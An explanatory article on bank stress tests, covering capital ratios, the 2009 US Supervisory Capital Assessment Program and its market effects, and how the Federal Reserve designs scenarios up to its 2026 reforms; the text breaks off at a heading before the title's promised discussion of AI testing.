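# Supervisory stress tests of banks, from the 2009 US test to today, and what they suggest for testing AI systems

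## What is a bank stress test?

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession or market crash. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it takes losses before depositors and other creditors do. Banks run these tests on themselves, and supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, run them too. Since 2009, supervisors in the United States and Europe have repeatedly tested their largest banks against a common scenario and published each bank's results.

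In June, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, published its latest stress test, which estimated how 32 large banks would fare if unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. It projected losses of more than $708 billion. Yet the banks' combined ratio of capital to risk-adjusted assets would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, largely because banks keep earning interest and fees in a recession, and that income would offset much of the losses.

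### The balance sheet and what capital does

A bank borrows money from depositors and investors and lends it to others. One side of its balance sheet lists its assets, which are the things it owns, such as cash, bonds, buildings and the loans it has made. The other side lists where the money came from. The bank must repay most of that money to depositors, bondholders and other banks. The rest is capital, mainly what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. The two sides always match, so capital equals assets minus debts.

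Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has already lent it out or bought something with it. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against the common description of banks as "holding" capital, as if it were cash in a vault. A bank can have plenty of capital and still run out of cash when too many depositors want their money on the same day. That is a liquidity problem, whereas the tests described here are mainly about solvency, meaning whether a bank's assets still exceed its debts.

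Capital absorbs a bank's losses. When a borrower defaults, the value of the bank's loans falls, but the bank still owes its depositors the same amount, so the loss reduces its capital. If losses exceed its capital, the bank's debts exceed its assets and it is insolvent.

Banks charge enough interest to cover the defaults they expect, so those defaults don't reduce their capital. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. If it charges everyone a little over 5% interest, the 95 who repay make up the full £100 and the bank breaks even. To extend their example, suppose fifteen people default because they all lost their jobs in the same slump. The bank is then more than £10 short, and only capital can cover the gap. Banks can estimate expected losses at least roughly from past data. Stress tests are meant to estimate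 the unexpected losses, which are much harder to predict because they tend to come when many borrowers default together.

### Risk weights and the capital ratio

Whether a given amount of capital is enough depends on what the bank owns. A portfolio of government bonds is less likely to produce a large loss than a portfolio of loans to small companies. Regulators therefore multiply each asset by a weight that rises with its assumed risk, and call the total risk-weighted assets. Take an imaginary Bank A, with weights picked for round numbers (the currency makes no difference):

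| Bank A's assets | Amount, billions | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Business loans | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 900 | | 500 |

Bank A has 60 billion of common equity tier 1 capital, or CET1. This is the most loss-absorbing kind, mostly ordinary shares and retained profits. Its CET1 ratio is

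CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets = 60 ÷ 500 = 12%.

That makes it a fairly typical large bank. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* give the combined ratio of the 32 banks in the 2026 test as 12.8% at the end of 2025, compared with 5.2% in early 2009. The 2009 figure uses a slightly different definition of capital and doesn't include data for every bank.

International standards, known as Basel III, set a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5%. They add a "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. A bank may use the buffer in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. Supervisors can add further buffers for very large banks or during credit booms. For Bank A, 7% means 35 billion of capital and 4.5% means 22.5 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stayed the same, it could lose 25 billion before using the conservation buffer and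 37.5 billion before falling below the minimum.

A bank can raise its capital ratio by increasing its capital or by reducing its risk-weighted assets. Bank A could reach 15% by raising 15 billion from shareholders. It could also replace 100 billion of business loans with government bonds, which would reduce its risk-weighted assets to 400 billion, and its existing 60 billion of capital would be 15% of that. This is fine if the bonds really are that much safer than the loans. But the risk weights are estimates, and under the more complex of the two Basel approaches to credit risk, banks calculate some of the inputs with their own models, subject to a regulator's approval.

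Regulators know about this weakness. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* defends a second, cruder requirement, the leverage ratio, as protection against errors in the weights. It divides capital by total exposures with no risk adjustment, which for Bank A gives roughly 60 ÷ 900, or 6.7%. Another issue of the same series reports that UK banks' average risk weights have fallen by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016, which the Bank of England attributes to changes in the mix and riskiness of their assets. That may well be right, but an outside investor would struggle to confirm it, so a cross-check that doesn't rely on the weights is useful.

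### Why outsiders find banks hard to value

Bank A's 12% is reliable only if its 900 billion of assets is valued correctly. Most of those assets are loans, and no exchange lists a current price for a loan to a local builder. The bank generally records such a loan at what the borrower owes, less "provisions", its deductions for losses. Farag and colleagues point out that the market value can be lower than the recorded one, in which case the accounts overstate the bank's ability to absorb losses.

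Accounting rules made this worse in the run-up to the 2008 crisis. A bank could recognise a loss only after the event that caused it, but it booked interest as it came in, including the part charged to cover future defaults. Profits could therefore look healthy until the losses arrived. A later international standard, IFRS 9, requires banks to provision earlier for losses they expect. *How resilient are UK banks* (2020), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argued that IFRS 9 still hid most expected losses. It also argued that capital ratios missed off-balance-sheet positions and assets that banks value with models because no market price exists. The paper is polemical, but the Bank of England's own primer also treats loan values and off-balance-sheet commitments as possible sources of hidden risk.

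A small uncertainty about the value of a bank's assets can mean a large uncertainty about its capital. Suppose an investor can't tell whether Bank A's business loans, which make up a third of its balance sheet, are worth 300 billion or 10% less, 270 billion. If the lower figure is right, the bank has 30 billion in capital, half of what it reports, and its capital ratio is a little over 6%.

Such doubts do damage even when they are wrong. A depositor who suspects that a bank is insolvent does better to withdraw early than to wait, particularly if deposit insurance doesn't cover the full amount. The bank may then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which creates the losses that people feared. When one bank fails, depositors and investors may assume that banks that hold similar loans or lent it money will fail too. A sound bank may therefore be treated much like an unsound one in a crisis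 if it can't prove that it is sound.

Supervisors are better placed than investors to assess a bank because they can demand detailed data on its loans that the public never sees. When they publish stress tests, they hope to use this data to assess every bank under the same harsh assumptions, and they hope outsiders will believe the results.

### The five parts of a supervisory test

A supervisory stress test consists of a scenario, models, a result for each bank, a consequence and publication. The scenario is a hypothetical path for unemployment, prices, interest rates and markets. Models estimate each bank's losses, income and capital under that scenario. In the American test, the Federal Reserve runs its own models on data that the banks report. The result is usually the fall in a bank's capital ratio, which varies widely between banks. In 2026 the Federal Reserve projected a median fall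 of 1.8 percentage points, with a fall of 8.2 points at Deutsche Bank's American arm and a rise of 1.9 points at the broker Charles Schwab. As a consequence, supervisors may require a bank to hold more capital, take less risk or manage its risks better. They may publish nothing, a full set of figures for each bank, or something in between.

A fall of 1.6 points would leave Bank A's ratio at 10.4%, comfortably above the 4.5% minimum, but a fall of 8.2 points would take it below the minimum, to 3.8%. Deutsche Bank's American arm stayed above the minimum because it started with a much higher ratio. No bank in the 2026 test came within two points of the minimum, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*.

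Some tests have an explicit pass mark, called the hurdle rate. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, defines it in its guidance *Stress testing* (2026) as the amount of capital that supervisors or others find acceptable after the projected stress. It can be the regulatory minimum or higher, and it can differ between banks. It is set well above zero because banks are expected to do more than survive; the Federal Reserve wants them to have enough capital to keep lending to households and businesses through a severe recession.

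Stress tests differ most in their consequences. US results normally feed into each bank's capital requirement, but the 2026 results did not. The Federal Reserve kept existing requirements in place until 2027, when it will use loss models revised after public comment. On 30 September 2026, it finalised changes meant to make the test more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile.

### What a stress test is not

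A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose if a particular recession came. The Federal Reserve did not expect unemployment of 10% in 2026, and FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes that the Fed insists the test is not a forecast. The Basel Committee asks for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", which need not be likely. The estimate is hard to check, because if no recession comes there is nothing to compare it with, and if one does come it will probably differ from the scenario in ways that matter.

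A supervisory test also differs from the risk measures that banks use internally. A common one is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one trading day in a hundred. Banks typically estimate it from past market moves, so it assumes conditions much like the recent past. It also doesn't measure how large the loss could be on that hundredth day. Banks run their own stress tests as well. Some cover the whole firm, while others, as the Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Stress Testing* explains, cover a single portfolio or even a single position. The Basel Committee wants banks to design these tests around their own weak points, and to include "reverse" tests that start from the bank's failure and work backwards to what could cause it. When a supervisor gives every bank the same scenario, it is less tailored to each bank's weak points, but people can compare the results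 across banks.

Stress tests partly overlap with ordinary capital rules. An ordinary requirement applies to a bank's current balance sheet, so Bank A, with a capital ratio of 12% today, meets a 7% requirement. A stress test projects the ratio forward, over nine quarters in the US, to find its lowest point. Ordinary rules also make some allowance for bad times through risk weights, but these apply asset by asset. A stress test changes unemployment, property prices and interest rates together and estimates the effects on the bank's income as well as its losses.

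### Who runs the tests

In the United States, the Federal Reserve runs the stress tests. It generally tests domestic banks with $250 billion or more in assets every year, along with some smaller ones that have particular risks, and most others above $100 billion every second year. It therefore tested 32 banks in 2026 but only 22 in 2025, so the totals for the two years are not fully comparable. Its method is top-down, meaning the supervisor's models produce the projections.

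In the European Union, an agency called the European Banking Authority (EBA) starts and coordinates the tests. Banks calculate their own results under common rules, an approach that the EBA's *EU-wide stress testing* calls bottom-up. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, and national supervisors check the banks' figures and use the results in their regular review of each bank. For the 2027 test, the EBA has made the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, a body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, responsible for the adverse scenario. The EBA will also project some kinds of income itself, or top-down. The 2025 test covered 64 banks, 51 of them from the euro area, according to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results*. The 2027 test will cover 63 banks, which together make up about 75% of the EU banking sector, according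 to Cyprus Mail's *EBA unveils simplified EU-wide bank stress test for 2027* (2026).

The Bank of England tests the main UK banks. Its Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual firms, and its Financial Policy Committee looks at the financial system as a whole.

### Stress testing before 2009

Large international banks were stress testing their trading desks by the early 1990s, and a 1996 amendment to the Basel rules required some of them to do so. The International Monetary Fund later used similar exercises when it assessed whole countries' financial systems. The financial crisis showed that much of this work had been poor. According to the Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018), the committee issued its first set of principles in May 2009 to address the weaknesses. That same month, American supervisors published bank-by-bank results from a test of 19 of the country's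 largest banking groups.

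## Did the 2009 US test restore confidence in the banks?

The test probably helped, but it came with so much other government support that nobody can say how much of the recovery it caused. At the start of March 2009, shares in the large banks that supervisors were testing had lost about three-quarters of their value since October 2007. By October 2009, they had doubled from that March level. Supervisors had told ten banks to raise more capital, and nine had done so without turning to the Treasury's new rescue fund.

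The Treasury announced the test on 10 February 2009. By then the banks involved, and the firms they had taken over, had lost about $400 billion in 18 months. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, explained the test's purpose in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a speech he gave four days after the results came out. He said investors expected heavy losses but were also unusually unsure how heavy they would be. The test was meant to narrow that uncertainty.

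### How the test worked

The test, officially called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), was compulsory for every American banking group with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2008. These 19 groups held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Most were ordinary commercial banks, but they also included Goldman Sachs, the insurer MetLife and the car lender GMAC.

The Federal Reserve described the two scenarios in a design paper with the same title as Bernanke's speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The baseline for output and unemployment was the average of three surveys of professional forecasters. The "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession, and it alone determined how much capital each bank needed.

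| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output (real GDP) | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Forecasters' past errors implied a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the adverse scenario. The Federal Reserve said the scenario was not a worst case.

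Each group first estimated its own losses and income. Supervisors gave the groups a range of loss rates for each type of loan as a guide. In the adverse scenario, the two-year range was 7–8.5% for first mortgages and 18–20% for credit cards. A group could use a rate outside the range if it had evidence to support it. The five groups with the largest trading books also estimated what they would lose if markets moved as sharply as they had in late 2008.

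The banks submitted their figures in early March, and more than 150 examiners, economists and analysts reviewed them. According to Bernanke, examiners first looked for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, and made the banks correct them. They then adjusted loss rates using their own judgement and the results from other banks. Finally, they ran statistical models on detailed loan data to estimate losses in the same way at every bank. The method combined bottom-up and top-down approaches, and the published estimates were the supervisors' own.

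The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed participants for its review of the test, *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010). Most were satisfied with how the supervisors ran the test, but several bank officials complained that the Federal Reserve wanted full documentation of their assumptions and did not fully explain how it estimated losses itself.

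A bank had to end 2010 with Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 common capital of at least 4%. The 6% figure was the existing threshold for a "well capitalized" bank. Preferred shares, which normally pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares if the bank fails, counted towards Tier 1 but not Tier 1 common, the forerunner of today's CET1. The 4% target was harder to meet because the Treasury had put much of its earlier rescue money into banks as preferred shares. It held $216 billion of them in the 19 groups.

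### How $185 billion became $74.6 billion

On 7 May the Federal Reserve published the results in a companion paper, also called *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). In the adverse scenario, the 19 groups would lose $599.2 billion over two years. Their income, after setting aside reserves for 2011, would cover $362.9 billion of this. Nine groups would still meet both targets. The other ten would have needed another $185 billion of capital, measured from the end of 2008. Almost all of that was common equity, because the banks had nearly enough Tier 1 capital in total.

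Citigroup accounted for half of the $185 billion. Its Tier 1 capital of $118.8 billion was a healthy-looking 11.9% of its risk-weighted assets, but only $22.9 billion of it was common equity. Supervisors projected losses of $104.7 billion and income of $49 billion, leaving a shortfall of $55.7 billion, more than twice its common equity. To absorb that shortfall and still have common equity equal to 4% of risk-weighted assets, Citigroup would have needed roughly $73 billion more. Supervisors set the official figure at $92.6 billion after allowing for taxes, preferred dividends and assets that a coming accounting change would bring onto its balance sheet.

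By May, however, Citigroup needed only $5.5 billion. It had agreed to sell businesses and had offered to exchange preferred shares for ordinary ones, which brings in no new money but makes existing capital better at absorbing losses. These steps and its first-quarter results reduced its need by $87.1 billion. For all ten groups, the equivalent reduction was $110.4 billion, which left $74.6 billion to raise. Almost $20 billion of the reduction came from first-quarter earnings above what the scenario assumed.

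The final figure of $74.6 billion came partly from argument as well as from a model, though that doesn't make it wrong. A Yale case study by Ross, Rhee and Metrick, *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, reports that market participants had questioned whether first-quarter results would count, and that regulators took some time to decide they would. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report from 9 May that banks had won concessions worth billions on some of the early estimates.

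### Who raised the money

The ten groups had until 8 June to submit a plan and until 9 November to raise the capital. The table combines the Federal Reserve's results with GAO's record of what each group had raised by the deadline.

| Group | Need at end of 2008, $ billion | Still to raise in May 2009, $ billion | Raised by 9 November, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
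| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Total | 185.0 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

Some banks raised capital quickly. Wells Fargo issued $8.6 billion of shares and debt the day after the results, and Morgan Stanley issued $8 billion. Others sold businesses or converted preferred shares, and Citigroup met its remaining need through conversion alone.

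GMAC was the only group to miss the deadline, and the only one of the ten whose need had grown since the end of 2008. It was also the only one of the 19 with no projected income to offset its losses in the adverse scenario. Supervisors projected a small negative figure. GMAC lent to car buyers while General Motors and Chrysler were heading for bankruptcy, and supervisors allowed for the damage the bankruptcies might do to it. When these cost GMAC less than supervisors had feared, supervisors cut its requirement by $1.8 billion. On 30 December, the Treasury put another $3.8 billion into GMAC from its rescue programme for the car industry.

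The Treasury had set up a different fund for the banks in the test, the Capital Assistance Program, and promised capital to any that could not raise enough privately. Ross and colleagues describe terms that were generous in a crisis but unattractive to a bank with other options. The Treasury would buy preferred shares with a 9% dividend. If conditions worsened, the bank could convert them into ordinary shares at 10% below its share price on 9 February. In return, the bank had to accept limits on executive pay, dividends and share buybacks. No bank applied, and the Treasury closed the programme on the day of the November deadline.

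### What happened in the markets

GAO tracked share prices and the cost of credit default swaps, which are a kind of insurance against a borrower's default. A price of 614 basis points means that insuring $10 million of a bank's debt cost $614,000 a year. The figures below are for the first business day of each month, so the May figures predate the test's results.

| 2009 | Shares of 18 tested groups, change since October 2007 | S&P 500, change since October 2007 | Default swaps on 12 tested groups, basis points |
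|---|---|---|---|
| February | −68% | −47% | 328 |
| March | −75% | −55% | 614 |
| April | −68% | −48% | 589 |
| May | −61% | −43% | 421 |
| June | −55% | −39% | 245 |
| October | −47% | −33% | 194 |

Bank share prices don't clearly show that the test restored confidence. They fell after the Treasury announced the test in February, and some bank and rating agency officials told GAO that announcing it almost three months before the results may have made investors more nervous. Prices then rose by about 54% between early March and early May, before the results came out, compared with about 35% over the next five months.

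Default swap prices are more consistent with the test having restored confidence. They fell by about 40% in the month the results came out, the steepest monthly fall in the table. American banks' issuance of common equity changed even more abruptly, rising from $0.2 billion in the first quarter of 2009 to $62.9 billion in the second, more than in the whole of 2008. According to GAO, the surge came after the results. A rise in issuance was inevitable because supervisors had just ordered several banks to raise capital, but investors who had been avoiding banks for months chose to buy the shares.

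### What investors already knew

If the test calmed investors by informing them, the results must have contained something they didn't know. In 2010 Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for signs of this in share prices. They used an event study, which compares a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement a statistical model predicts. They treated any abnormal movement as a sign that investors had learned something.

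They studied four events. The first was the announcement of the test on 10 February. The second, which they called the clarification, ran from 23 to 25 February, when the Treasury released the terms of its capital programme and Bernanke told Congress that the results would not be a basis for nationalising banks. The third and fourth were the publication of the method in April and of the results in May.

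Investors already knew a good deal about which banks were weak, so supervisors did not need to tell them. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) describes how the share prices of banks that later had to raise capital diverged from those of the other banks in early 2009, well before the Treasury announced the test.

Investors didn't know how weak the banks that the test found short of capital were. Shares in those banks rose relative to the others when the results came out, which at first surprised the researchers. One explanation is that investors had expected worse. To check this, the researchers needed a measure of the shortfall that investors expected at each bank. They used the reaction of its shares to the clarification in February, reasoning that a promise of capital and a promise not to nationalise would matter only to a bank that investors expected to fail the test.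 After they controlled for this measure, a larger announced shortfall went with a significantly lower return.

This is good evidence that the results were informative, though it comes from fewer than 20 companies and an indirect measure of expectations. A later study by Neretina and co-authors (2020) also found that stock and credit markets moved after US stress test results were published. The evidence that the information ended the panic is weaker. Morgan's conclusion depends on the premise that the panic was basically about a lack of information. The weaker banks' shares also responded strongly to the clarification, which contained no information about any bank's loans. Investors learned from it what the government would do, which seems to have mattered a great deal to them.

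### Other explanations for the recovery

The Treasury's promise of capital is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the test, because it was part of the same plan. Investors could buy shares in a weak bank in May knowing that the government would fill any capital gap the bank couldn't fill itself. No bank applied for the capital, which the Treasury took as a sign that the test and its other measures had worked. Banks may also have disliked the terms or feared the stigma of applying. But even unused, the promise could have made private investors more willing to buy shares. Some observers told GAO that publishing stress test results without a public backstop could cause runs on the weaker banks. Europe's supervisors published detailed results in July 2010, and some of the banks they passed soon needed rescue.

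Investors may have gained confidence in the government rather than in the banks. Some people saw the $100 billion threshold as defining an official list of banks that were too big to fail, according to another government report summarised by Ross and colleagues. During 2009 the rating agency Moody's upgraded debt at the six largest American banks because it thought government support very likely. Standard & Poor's said its rating of Citigroup would have been four notches lower without such support. This weakens the evidence from default swaps in particular, since they pay out when a bank fails to pay its creditors. If the government seems sure to protect those creditors, the swaps get cheaper whether or not the bank is sound.

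Before the test, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already expanded its guarantees of bank debts, the Treasury had injected capital, and the Federal Reserve was lending heavily. Bernanke credited these steps with averting a disaster in the autumn of 2008 but argued that they had not dealt with the fear of future losses. The fall in share prices supports his view, since the tested banks lost more than half of their remaining value between early November and early March. The earlier measures may have been necessary for the recovery, but they had not started one on their own.

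On 9 April, the body that sets American accounting standards also relaxed the rules on writing down debt securities whose market price had fallen. A bank would have to record the full loss only if it intended to sell the security, or would probably have to, before the price recovered. The change didn't improve the test results, because supervisors refused to apply it in the adverse scenario and wrote impaired securities down to market value. But it could have raised the profits that investors expected banks to report. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because bank shares had already risen by more than a quarter during March, though investors may have expected the change.

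Finally, the whole stock market was recovering, with the S&P 500 up about 25% between early March and early May. Bank shares had fallen further than the market and could be expected to rebound more, so some of their 54% rise was probably part of the general recovery. But fear of a banking collapse had helped push the market down, so growing confidence in the banks may also have helped it recover.

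None of this evidence isolates the effect of the test. The most defensible claim is that the test and the promise of capital worked together, with the test estimating any capital shortfall at each bank and the promise making it safe to publish those estimates.

### Was the scenario too mild?

When the Federal Reserve published its method in April, many observers objected that the adverse scenario wasn't severe enough. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in its design paper that the economy had worsened since February, noting that forecasters now expected unemployment to average 9.3% in 2010, up from 8.8% in the baseline. That was still one percentage point below the adverse scenario's figure.

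The critics were soon proved right about unemployment. GAO's figures show that it was higher in every quarter of 2009 than in the adverse scenario, which was supposed to have a one-in-ten chance of happening. At the end of the year it reached 10.0%, compared with 9.7% in the scenario.

House prices, however, fell by only about 2% in 2009, against about 21% in the adverse path that GAO used. GAO halved the two-year loss projections to compare them with 2009 results. On that basis, the 19 groups should have lost $229.4 billion on loans, but they lost $141.2 billion, or 38% less. They lost 62% less than projected on first mortgages. They made gains on their securities and trading books, where supervisors had projected large losses. Halving is crude, because losses rarely arrive evenly over two years, and the trading figures include income from customers that GAO couldn't separate out. But the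 gap is large enough that a fair amount of error wouldn't close it.

Losses could be lower than projected even though unemployment was higher than in the scenario, because the supervisors had assumed harsh loss rates. They projected that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, more than in any two-year period since 1920. The worst figure from the Great Depression was just under 9%, when unemployment was around 25%. Unemployment in the 2009 scenario was about 10%. Some bankers told GAO that the loss rates fit a worse recession than the one in the scenario. Nearly all of them thought the loss rates were the better guide to how tough the test was.

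Other assumptions made the test tougher still. The supervisors gave banks no credit for new lending, which was generally safer than their old loans, and little for cutting costs as income fell. Banks also had to finish 2010 with enough reserves for 2011, which some regarded as adding a third year of stress. The test's loss rates were roughly in line with outside estimates, though. Bernanke cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that implied losses of about 8% over the lifetime of the loans, and a rating agency's figure of about 4¾% a year.

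The critics were right about unemployment, but the test as a whole was harsher than its headline scenario, at least judging by 2009. That was partly luck, because nobody knew in February that house prices would stop falling so soon. The loss estimates were less reliable for individual banks than for the group. In 2009 alone, GMAC lost more in several categories than supervisors had projected for the full two years.

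## How do supervisors choose a scenario and decide how severe it should be?

Supervisors usually start from past recessions and then adjust for how healthy the economy looks today. The Federal Reserve has written rules for some of the most important numbers in its scenarios, so anyone who knows the current unemployment rate can guess fairly well how high it will go in the next one. The Bank of England follows a similar principle but leaves more to its committees' judgement.

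### Why "severe" and "plausible" pull apart

The Basel Committee calls for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", but these two requirements conflict. Deeper recessions do more damage to banks but are rarer, so supervisors have few past examples from which to judge how likely another one is. If they insist on a precedent, they will leave out every crisis that doesn't have one. Before 2007, the United States had not had a nationwide collapse in house prices since the Great Depression. Many bankers would have thought a 30% fall far-fetched, but the US test now routinely includes falls of that size.

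If the scenario is too mild, weak banks look safe. If it is too harsh, banks may have to hold capital against something that will never happen, and they have good reason to dismiss the result. Estimating the scenario's probability doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate may be wrong. In 2009, unemployment rose above the path in an adverse scenario that, judging by forecasters' past errors, had a one-in-ten chance of occurring.

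Severity also depends on the bank. A jump in unemployment hurts a credit card lender badly but may hardly affect a firm that mostly trades bonds. It also depends on the models, as the harsh loss rates in the 2009 test showed.

### The Federal Reserve's rules for unemployment and house prices

The Federal Reserve first published its approach to scenario design in a 2013 policy statement. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which proposes revisions, describes that approach. The "severely adverse" scenario resembles the severe American recessions since the Second World War. The Federal Reserve sets the path of unemployment first, then chooses matching paths for output and other measures of activity, because these tend to move together in a recession. It can also add "salient risks", meaning dangers that look unusually high at the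 time.

Under the 2013 rule, unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10%, it generally rises to 10% anyway, which is roughly where it peaked in the worst recent recessions. In short:

peak unemployment = the larger of 10% and (starting rate + 3 to 5 points).

| Starting unemployment | Peak after a rise of 3 to 5 points | Peak in the scenario | Rise in the scenario |
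|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 7.5% to 9.5% | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 8% | 11% to 13% | 11% to 13% | 3 to 5 points |

If unemployment starts at 4.5%, even the largest normal rise would leave it below 10%, so the 10% floor sets the peak. If it starts at 8%, the floor is irrelevant and the Federal Reserve has to choose a rise from the normal range. Unemployment peaks higher in the second case but rises less. For starting rates below 5%, each point lower adds a point to the rise in the scenario.

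The Federal Reserve designed the rule this way to counteract the credit cycle. In a boom, few borrowers default and profits are high, which encourages banks to lend more and pay out more. A test that always added four points to unemployment would give its mildest results at such times. In a slump, the same test could push banks to cut lending when the economy most needs it. In a 2019 revision, the Federal Reserve explained that it might choose a rise of less than four points when unemployment is high but the labour market is improving and banks have already taken many of the losses from the last recession.

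The same revision added a rule for house prices, based on their ratio to disposable income per person. The ratio falls by 25% or by enough to reach its low point after the 2008 crisis, whichever is larger. Suppose that low point is 100. If the ratio now stands at 140, it must fall by 29%. If it stands at 110, a 9% fall would reach the low point, so the 25% minimum applies. The rule is harsher when houses are expensive relative to incomes. House prices fall by a slightly different percentage from the ratio, because incomes also change during the scenario.

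Both rules respond only to the danger signs they measure. Companies could borrow recklessly for years without much effect on unemployment or house prices, and the Federal Reserve would then have to use its discretion over the other variables to respond.

That discretion has been considerable, as the last three scenarios show:

| Scenario | Starting unemployment | Peak unemployment | Fall in house prices | Fall in commercial property prices |
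|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7% | 10% | 36% | 40% |
| 2025 | 4.1% | 10% | 33% | 30% |
| 2026 | 4.5% | 10% | 30% | 39% |

The scenario's rise in unemployment got smaller each year as the starting rate went up, as the rule implies. Commercial property prices had no numerical rule in 2024 or 2025, and their assumed fall went from 40% to 30% and then back to 39%. A bank with many office loans could reasonably ask how much of the change in its results came from its own lending and how much from the Federal Reserve's choice of scenario.

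### The 2026 scenario

In the 2026 scenario, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. Prices of risky assets drop, markets stop working properly for some months, and households and companies cut spending. A long global recession follows. Banks with large trading books also face the global market shock, a set of sudden moves in market prices. Banks with large trading or custody businesses have to absorb the default of the counterparty that would cost them most.

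The Federal Reserve proposed the scenario in October 2025, asked for public comments and received five. Its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) records that nobody asked for a fundamentally different kind of scenario, but that one commenter called the recession and the market shock overly severe and implausible given market conditions at the time.

The final version, published on 4 February, generally kept the proposal's story and severity and updated the starting values with newer data, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 final supervisory stress test scenarios* (2026). Officials also made the market shock smaller for certain commodities and for agency pass-through securities, which are bonds that pass homeowners' mortgage payments on to investors and are backed by a government-linked agency. In a memo, the Federal Reserve postponed decisions on comments about the models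 and the wider scenario framework.

One of the seven governors, Michael Barr, dissented. In his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he objected mainly to the models, "apart from the scenarios themselves". He considered a weaker test less credible, and said the Federal Reserve had made several model changes that reduced the test's severity and had left out others that would have kept it realistic.

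The June results gave his complaint some support. American Banker reported that the banks' combined capital ratio fell by less than in any test since the Federal Reserve reformed the system in 2020. But a smaller rise in unemployment, safer loans or higher income could also have reduced the fall, and the headline figure doesn't separate these from the model changes.

### What changed in September 2026

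Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 30 September to adopt a revised framework. The Brazilian news site TNOnline summarised the announcement in *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Every year, the board will invite comments on the scenarios and any important changes to the models. The new rules also update the guidance on scenario design and set the models for the 2027 test. Under a separate rule, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years when it sets that bank's capital requirement.

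The final rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, which extended numerical guides to more variables. A guide limits how far officials can move a variable from one year to the next without explaining why, so swings like the one in commercial property should become less common. But officials have less room to respond to a new danger that the guides don't cover.

For its 2026 scenario, the Federal Reserve used a model of the whole economy to project some of the variables, including output, disposable income, inflation and the three-month interest rate. One commenter tried to reproduce the figures from the published documentation and couldn't, which suggests that publishing a method doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the numbers.

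The biggest change for banks with large trading books is that they will face two global market shocks a year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count. The main scenario unfolds over nine quarters, but a market shock hits all at once. It specifies how far share prices, interest rates, currencies, commodities and the prices of risky bonds move. A trading bank can hold positions that gain from a price fall as well as positions that lose from it, so a single shock may happen to miss its weak points. Take two imaginary banks:

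| | Loss in shock 1, $ billion | Loss in shock 2, $ billion | Loss that counts, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank X | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Bank Y | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 16 |

With only the first shock, Bank Y would look much safer than it is. The new rule reveals its weakness, but also raises the total loss above what either shock produces alone. If the Federal Reserve kept each shock as harsh as before, projected losses for trading banks as a group would be larger. The Federal Reserve expects the whole package of changes not to materially change total capital requirements, so milder shocks or other changes would have to offset the increase.

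Barr cast the only vote against the changes. He said they would significantly weaken the test, and he feared the country would come to rely on a test that could no longer show whether the largest banks had enough capital. In February he had criticized particular model changes, but by September he also objected to the framework that will govern future tests.

### Can plausibility be measured?

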